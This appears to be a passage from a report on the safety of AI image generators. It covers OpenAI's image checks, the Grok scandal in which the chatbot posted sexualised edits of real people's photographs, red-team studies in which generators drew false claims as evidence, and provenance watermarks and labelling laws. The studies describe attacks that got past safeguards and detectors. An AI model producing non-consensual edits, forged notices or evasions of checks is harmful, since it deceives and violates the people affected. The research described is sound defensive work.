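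Results varied widely by category. When prompts sought sexual pictures, Sunburst produced a safe one 10.4% of the time, the checks blocked nearly all the others, and 0.52% got through. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, 86.9% of the pictures were safe, the checks blocked 10.2%, and 2.86% got through. By the same rough method, the checks missed about a fifth of the wrongdoing pictures they should have stopped. This estimate seems to rest on only about seven missed pictures, since the percentages fit a group of about 245 prompts. Still, it would make sense for the checks to miss a larger share of wrongdoing pictures than sexual ones, because nudity is visible in the picture itself, while a document's usefulness for a crime depends more on context.

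Neither card reports how often the checks block acceptable requests, though OpenAI published such figures for GPT-4o in 2025. Without them for the newer models, outsiders can't tell whether a lower rate of unsafe pictures came from more accurate checks or from blocking more of everything. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contributors complain that requests that work in ChatGPT fail when a developer's software sends them. According to one error message, the check on the finished picture blocked it as sexual. These few complaints can't establish how often acceptable requests are blocked.

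OpenAI released the next version on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that it works 50% faster and can make short animations. OpenAI says a separate system card covers its safety evaluations and safeguards. People now create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, up from 3 billion in September, so a few points of recall make a large difference. At an invented rate of one rule-breaking picture in 10,000, there would be 400,000 a week without checks. About 16,000 of those would get through with 96.1% recall, and 50,000 with 87.5%.

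### Grok and photographs of real people

OpenAI's tests measure whether its checks work on a fixed set of prompts. A scandal at xAI showed that much of the risk also depends on who can call an image tool and whose photographs they can use with it.

In December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real people. Someone could reply to a public post with a photograph, mention Grok, and ask it to change the person's clothes. Grok then posted the edited picture in the same thread. The person shown had not agreed to the edit, and strangers could see it immediately.

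With a private image tool, an abuser has to save the photograph, upload it and then publish the result. On X, an abuser could do all of this with a single reply. Anyone reading the thread could also see how to do the same, which probably helped the practice spread.

On 9 January, xAI began accepting image requests in Grok's replies only from paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. The following week, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

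Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of generated images that people mistake for evidence, reports that Canada's privacy commissioner found Grok's sexualised deepfakes had violated consent requirements.

A better picture classifier would have solved only part of the problem, because it can detect a bikini but not whether the person wearing it has consented. A ban on all such edits of real people avoids that question, though it also blocks edits by a swimwear company that has its model's permission. That seems a minor drawback when the alternative is to trust whoever types the reply about consent.

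### False claims drawn as evidence

Image checks are supposed to catch sexual pictures. The nine categories in OpenAI's September results include hate, self-harm, political content and fabricated depictions of real people, but none covers false claims in general.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested what happens when someone asks for a picture that presents a false claim as fact. They began with 1,586 candidate claims about real people, places and organisations. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers collected or wrote 239. Five people reviewed the claims and removed any that were ambiguous or hard to verify. The team kept 1,000, divided equally among ten subjects such as elections, disasters and health.

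The team requested each claim in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a phone alert, a textbook page and a printed notice in a public place. They gave the resulting 10,000 prompts to four commercial image generators. GPT-5.4 rated how completely each picture conveyed the claim, and an attempt counted as a success only if it scored five out of five. Separately, the team asked each generator whether the claims were true.

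| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Pictures that fully conveyed the claim | Public notices only | Documentary photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% | 84.6% | 23.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% | 88.8% | 17.5% |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% | 89.5% | 23.0% |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked, yet still drew convincing evidence for most of them. The other two generators often failed to recognise that the claims were false, so better knowledge would also help them. Simple requests succeeded 74% of the time on average across the four generators. The team's automated attack raised this to about 97%.

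The false public notices are the most relevant to the strike. All four generators drew at least 84% of them in full, so faking a transit operator's announcement would probably take no special skill.

Ye and colleagues take the low rate for documentary photographs as a sign of stronger safeguards. That may be partly right, but the scoring could also explain it. A photograph of a flooded street can't easily show which official ordered what, which a notice can state in words. GPT-Image-2's photographs averaged about four out of five for conveying the claim, which suggests that many failures were incomplete pictures rather than refusals.

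The same researchers had 20 people rate how authentic a sample of 1,000 pictures looked, and GPT-Image-2's pictures scored highly across the formats. The raters judged appearance and had no source to check or decision to make, so the study doesn't show how many people would believe such a picture on a station door.

Ordinary filters caught few of the false claims, since most were designed to detect other things. Six existing tools, including keyword lists and classifiers for sexual content, stopped between 1.7% and 31.4% of attempts with GPT-Image-2. An instruction to verify the claim before drawing stopped 76.2% of attempts with GPT-Image-2 and 93.0% with Nano Banana 2, but only 35.7% with Grok Imagine 2.0, which often failed to identify the claims as false.

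The large advantage of verification over most of the filters is more convincing than the exact defence percentages. An attempt counted as stopped if the picture scored below five, even if the generator had drawn most of the false claim. In the main results, 23% of GPT-Image-2's pictures scored below five with no added defence, but only 8.8% did in the defence test with a keyword filter, so the two tests can't have used the same attempts under the same conditions.

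### Judging what a picture is for

A picture can also cause harm without making a false factual claim, for example by imitating a bank's login page. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm, harm that comes from what a picture helps someone do. Its 669 prompts cover five uses: guiding a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, borrowing an institution's authority, and presenting harmful content persuasively. At least four of five reviewers had to approve each prompt, and one criterion was that the prompt stated a clear harmful aim.

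The 11 generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 5.38%, but it was also the most capable. Of its pictures that the team assessed, 94.6% scored above four out of five for fulfilling the harmful purpose. Generators that followed prompts more accurately also tended to produce more harmful results. More legible text, for example, is useful for ordinary office work but also makes a fake receipt more convincing.

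GPT Image 2 is the model behind Images 2.0, for which OpenAI reported 99% safe results. Zhu and colleagues' results differ largely because they defined harm differently. OpenAI graded pictures against its own policies, while Zhu and colleagues asked whether the picture would serve the purpose in the prompt. They don't claim that anyone used the pictures successfully, and their prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests.

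The study also had five people rate 100 pairs, each presenting the same harmful content as a picture and as text. They judged the pictures more useful for all five purposes, especially for fabricated evidence and imitation interfaces. People expect a receipt or a login page to have a certain layout, which a written description lacks.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether software could recognise 500 of the harmful pictures. Existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of them, and GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy caught 62.6%. GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% when the researchers split the judgement into separate questions for each harmful use: whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the design supports that harm. A picture passes if something in it removes the danger, such as context that makes it obvious the picture is fake.

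The question-by-question method raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures of similar kinds. This is encouraging, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 2%. At 4 billion pictures a week, even a 1% rate would wrongly block 40 million. The method also averages 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one, which seems practical for documents and official-looking notices, but perhaps not for every picture.

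OpenAI already judges some pictures by what they could help someone do. While testing Images 2.0, it asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of them accurate enough to help, so OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and now applies it to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. A similar policy could in principle cover forged public notices, but deciding whether a notice is false is harder than deciding whether a diagram explains how to make a toxin.

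### Should a generator refuse to draw a false claim?

The case for refusing rests on how people treat pictures. Ye and colleagues argue that an image generator can give a false claim the layout and authority of a trusted source. The person who asked for the picture knows where it came from, but people who see it later don't have the prompt. Official-looking evidence has also become quick to make, while checking it still takes time.

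Such pictures have already caused trouble. Wu and colleagues report that Google removed an image generator from Google Earth in 2026 after people spread misleading reconstructions made with it. People normally open Google Earth to see what a place looks like, so they are more likely to believe an invented scene with the same surroundings. In April of that year, Chinese newspapers reported on fabricated corporate notices and altered identity documents. Wu and colleagues stress that we can't tell from public reports how common the problem is.

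Image generators that can search the web may make such pictures more convincing. Wu and colleagues point out that a system could look up a real street sign or company logo and put it in a picture of an event that never happened. Someone who checks the sign would find it's real and might trust the rest of the picture.

Many legitimate requests involve false claims. A satirist may want an absurd front page, a teacher may need a fake health notice for a lesson on spotting hoaxes, and a film crew may want a newspaper announcing a fictional war. OpenAI cited satire and education in 2025 when it began allowing pictures of public figures. Yet its Images 2.5 card lists religious satire among the content it wants to guard against, so satire can be restricted even under rules that weren't written to judge truth.

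*False Claims, Credible Images* doesn't show how often a truth check would interfere with such work, because it excludes fiction, unresolved controversies and ambiguous statements. Excluding them was sensible for measuring falsehood, but those requests would cause most of the disputes. A verification step that stops 93% of clear falsehoods might also stop a large share of the satire.

Truth is also harder to judge outside a benchmark. Five reviewers had agreed that the test claims were false, and two of the generators recognised all of them as false. But a model's training data can't show whether the 8:10 train is running on the morning of the strike. The model would have to search, and SafeSearch showed how readily agents repeat false claims from web pages. A truth check might therefore approve a forged notice because a planted page supports it, or reject the manager's correct poster because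 of an old timetable. For elections and wars, it would also give a few companies considerable power over which disputed claims people may illustrate.

Determined forgers could also run models on their own computers, where a provider's checks don't apply. This only partly weakens the case for refusal, because running a model locally takes equipment and effort, and many hoaxes are probably made by people who would use whatever tool is easiest to get.

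A narrower rule is easier to defend than a general ban on false claims. A generator could refuse to forge a notice from a real, named organisation when there is good evidence that the claim is false, or it could offer a version with "satire" or "training example" in large letters across the middle. The front page for the film would need a separate exception, and a patient forger could edit out the words. But the rule would cover the pictures most likely to mislead strangers while still allowing novels, cartoons and most jokes.

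It would not catch a mistake in the manager's own poster, because she isn't impersonating the transit operator and both she and the agent treat the time given for the 8:10 as correct. Wu and colleagues recommend confirming important claims through an independent channel before acting on a picture. The manager could do this by checking the operator's timetable before she prints the poster.

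## 2026: marking generated pictures so that they can be recognised

Image checks finish before the office manager sees her poster, and other people cannot repeat them. Providers therefore add provenance signals, which are information attached to a file or embedded in it that lets others find out later where the picture came from. One kind is a signed record stored with the file, and another is an invisible pattern in the pixels. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding both to pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. By early December, the European Union, China and California had laws requiring providers to mark generated pictures.

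Marks are most useful against fakes, such as a generated photograph of a station notice that never existed.

### A signed record attached to the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for recording the history of a picture, video or sound file. The system's public name is Content Credentials, and each record is called a manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manifest contains signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

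For the poster, OpenAI's software would write a record stating, for example, which tool made the file and when. It would also compute a hash, a short code that depends on the picture's data and would almost certainly change if the data did. It would then sign the record with a private key that only OpenAI holds. Cameras can do the same. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that records information about itself, a small copy of the photograph, and hashes that tie the photograph to the record.

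A checking program then works through the record in the order that C2PA sets out. It finds the manifest and checks the signature, the time of signing, and whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate. Next it checks the individual statements and any earlier pictures that went into the file, and finally it compares the hash with the picture itself. A mismatch means that something changed after signing. Even if everything matches, the program still has to determine whether to trust the signer, because anyone can sign a false statement.

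*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, identifies only two security promises in it: a checker can detect tampering with the record, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The second promise is limited because the standard lets a signer exclude some parts of the file from the check. The critique also says promotional material has led people to expect more than this. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far when it describes the signature as assurance that the information in the record is accurate.

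The record is also easy to lose by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format can break the record, and most websites strip it from uploaded files. If the manager sends a colleague a screenshot of her poster, the colleague receives the timetable and the logo but no record of where they came from.

### A pattern hidden in the pixels

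SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind, puts a watermark in the picture itself, so a screenshot can carry it too. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. After an image model has finished a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes across it that people shouldn't notice. A second network, the decoder, can then score how likely a picture is to contain the watermark. It doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

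Google trains the two networks with pictures that it has altered at random, for example by cropping or compressing them. If *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *T* a random alteration, training tries to minimise the average of

error of *g* on *T*(*f*(*x*)) + error of *g* on *T*(*x*)

while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) below a fixed limit. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark, and the second for reporting one that isn't there. The limit forces a compromise, since a more visible pattern would be easier to detect.

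The watermark can also hold a short message, which Google can use to tell apart the models and companies that share the system. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, enough for a reference number but far less than a C2PA record can hold. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests combining the two, so that a checker could use a watermark that survives copying to find a fuller record stored elsewhere.

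Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs, using 30 everyday changes, including rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set the decoder so that it would wrongly report a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| Changes applied | Watermarks detected by SynthID | Watermarks detected by the next best system |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
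| All 30, at the strongest settings | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, at the strongest settings | 98.06% | 55.96% |

People looking for visible faults also found fewer in pictures marked by SynthID than in those marked by any of the seven rival systems. The results are excellent, but they come from Google's test of its own product. The test also used photographs, while the strike poster is mostly text on flat colour. Gowal and colleagues found logos and nearly uniform pictures harder to watermark without visible damage, and they note that a provider can choose to leave such pictures unmarked. The 30 digital changes also don't show whether the watermark would survive if someone photographed the printed poster.

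Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% matters when most pictures are unmarked. Suppose a news agency checks a million pictures and 1% of them carry the watermark. The decoder would find nearly all 10,000 marked pictures, but it would also flag about 990 unmarked ones, so about one positive result in eleven would be wrong. The agency could avoid most of these errors with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more watermarks.

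These figures also leave out deliberate attacks, such as removing a watermark from a fake or forging one on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. As one precaution, they make each pattern depend on the picture, so that a pattern taken from one picture shouldn't work on another.

### OpenAI adopts both signals

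OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its pictures in 2024, starting with DALL·E 3. On 19 May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark, which it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* called this the first use of SynthID in a major rival's pictures. Using both makes sense because the C2PA record holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

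OpenAI also joined C2PA's conformance programme, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes as formal certification that a product follows the specification. This should make it easier for other companies' software to read and preserve OpenAI's records. In September, OpenAI kept both signals in Images 2.5.

On the same day in May, OpenAI opened a preview of a public checking tool. Anyone can upload a picture, and the tool looks for a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark from OpenAI. The company added support for audio files and an API on 31 July, and the tool's page now also lists PDFs. The announcement includes no error rates.

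Classifiers that judge whether a picture looks generated don't need a mark, so they can be used on pictures that nobody has marked. OpenAI tried an experimental one in 2024. Gowal and colleagues consider such classifiers generally less reliable than looking for a mark, and expect the task to get harder as image models improve.

### What a result can prove

A positive result means that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show whether the content is accurate, unedited or in the right context, or who made it or why. The manager's poster would get the same result whether its time for the 8:10 train was right or wrong.

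The words "or exported" mean that a genuine photograph can also carry OpenAI's marks. If someone asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of a station notice, the exported version could be marked. An official notice can be marked too, since the transit operator's designer may have used an image generator. A newspaper that treated every positive result as proof of a hoax would sometimes reject genuine pictures.

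A signed record from a camera has the opposite weakness. If someone prints a false notice, tapes it to a station door and photographs it with a C2PA camera, the record can truthfully show that the photograph came from a camera. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* makes the general point that a valid signature can't establish that the scene is true.

A negative result proves even less, because the picture may have been made before OpenAI began adding the marks, or with an OpenAI product that doesn't add them. A website may also have stripped the record, and heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. OpenAI's tool isn't designed to recognise pictures from other companies' generators, so a forger who used one of those could get a negative result without removing anything. OpenAI sensibly designed the tool to draw no conclusion when it finds no signal.

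*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that an authenticator would have to distrust any picture without a mark to discourage people from removing C2PA records, and that this would require marks on every picture, generated or not. Marking every picture is a long way off. The first consumer camera with C2PA support, a Leica, came out only in October 2023, so such a rule would make almost every existing photograph suspect.

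### What happens when people post marked pictures

Most people will never upload a picture to a checking tool, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and show a label. Two audits by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that the networks often didn't do this.

In the first audit, in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

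Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The result depended on how Indicator made the content, which device it uploaded from and which platform it chose.

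These figures don't measure how often a mark survives posting. A label can be missing because the generator never attached a record, because the upload removed it, or because the platform read it but didn't display a label. All three seem to happen. Meta apparently wasn't adding C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai site, and Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms read the data only for internal purposes.

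The results for OpenAI's content were much better. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of it correctly in the March audit. The failures on those three platforms must therefore have involved content from Google's and Meta's tools. This suggests that labelling can work when a generator attaches a record and a platform looks for it. OpenAI hadn't yet adopted SynthID, so the audit can't show whether the watermark has since improved labelling.

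There is less independent evidence about detectors. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors at 13 companies, found them at six and fooled all but one of them. This shows that the tools can fail when someone tries to defeat them, but it doesn't give an error rate, and it can't be compared with Google's 99.98% figure for everyday changes.

### Do agents check the pictures they find?

An agent that searches for images could use these marks to avoid mistaking a generated picture for a photograph. The Vis-Poison experiments showed that models readily accept false visual details.

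OpenAI's pages about its checking tool describe its use by people who upload files and developers who call the API. They don't mention ChatGPT's search, the built-in search tool or any other agent checking the pictures it retrieves. OpenAI may run such checks without announcing them, but a developer shouldn't assume that it does.

Developers also can't expect the model to detect a mark on its own. A model that receives only a picture's pixels can't read a record stored beside them, and detecting a SynthID watermark requires a decoder trained for it. Separate software would have to check each file before the model receives it and add the result to the context as text.

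A developer could build this with OpenAI's API. When the agent found a photograph of a notice about the strike, the software would send the file to be checked and tell the agent if the picture carried OpenAI's marks. The agent could then look for the same information on the operator's website before copying anything. The check would miss unmarked pictures and those from most other generators, and it would slow every image search. The delay would probably be worthwhile for news and public notices, where a fake photograph does the most harm, but not when an agent is looking for wallpaper.

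The software should also not tell the agent that an unmarked picture is authentic. A model could easily misread "no signal found" as evidence of authenticity, and an attacker would then benefit from using a generator that adds no marks.

### Labelling laws in force in December 2026

| Place | Start date | Hidden mark | Visible label on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Required | Required for deepfakes |
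| China | 1 September 2025 | Required | Required from covered services, with an exception on request |
| California | 2 August 2026 for large providers | Required | Providers must offer the option |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate pictures, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that systems launched on or after 2 August had no grace period. Images 2.5 and 2.6 both came out after 2 August.

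The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that companies and other organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to tell people when they show them a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest that no human has reviewed. In Europe, the manager's provider would have to mark the file, but she probably wouldn't have to label the poster, because a plain timetable is probably not a deepfake.

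Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code generally calls for more than one layer of marking, which fits OpenAI's combination of C2PA and SynthID. The firm adds that fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. xAI is not on the list but must still obey the law.

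The July amendment also responds to the kind of abuse people committed with Grok. Since 2 December, the European Union has banned AI systems intended to make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can be expected to produce such pictures. The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the bikini edits on X would probably fall outside it.

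California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generators have more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), they must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free public detection tool. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals can't sue under the act.

The part of the law most relevant to Indicator's findings isn't in force yet. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms to detect standard provenance data from 1 January 2027, according to the official summary reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that platforms must also show the data to users and not remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer users of new models a hidden disclosure for their own pictures.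 If platforms comply, an agent or a reader who finds a picture on a social network should be able to see its history much more often than in March 2026.

China acted earlier and went further, with labelling rules that its internet regulator and three other government bodies issued in March 2025 and that took effect that September. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the rules require a noticeable label at a suitable place on a generated picture. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a number for the content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English summary in a database of AI laws, adds that platforms must verify, disclose and preserve the labels.

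A label like this would still be visible on the manager's printed poster, so her colleagues would know that AI had made it. In Europe or California she could get a similar result by asking ChatGPT to include a visible OpenAI watermark, but she would have to think of it herself. Under the Chinese rules, a user can still ask for a picture without the visible label, according to a copy of the text published by Zhejiang A&F University. The provider may supply one if its agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must log who received the picture and keep the log for at least six months. Anyone who publishes the picture online has to declare that AI made it. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.
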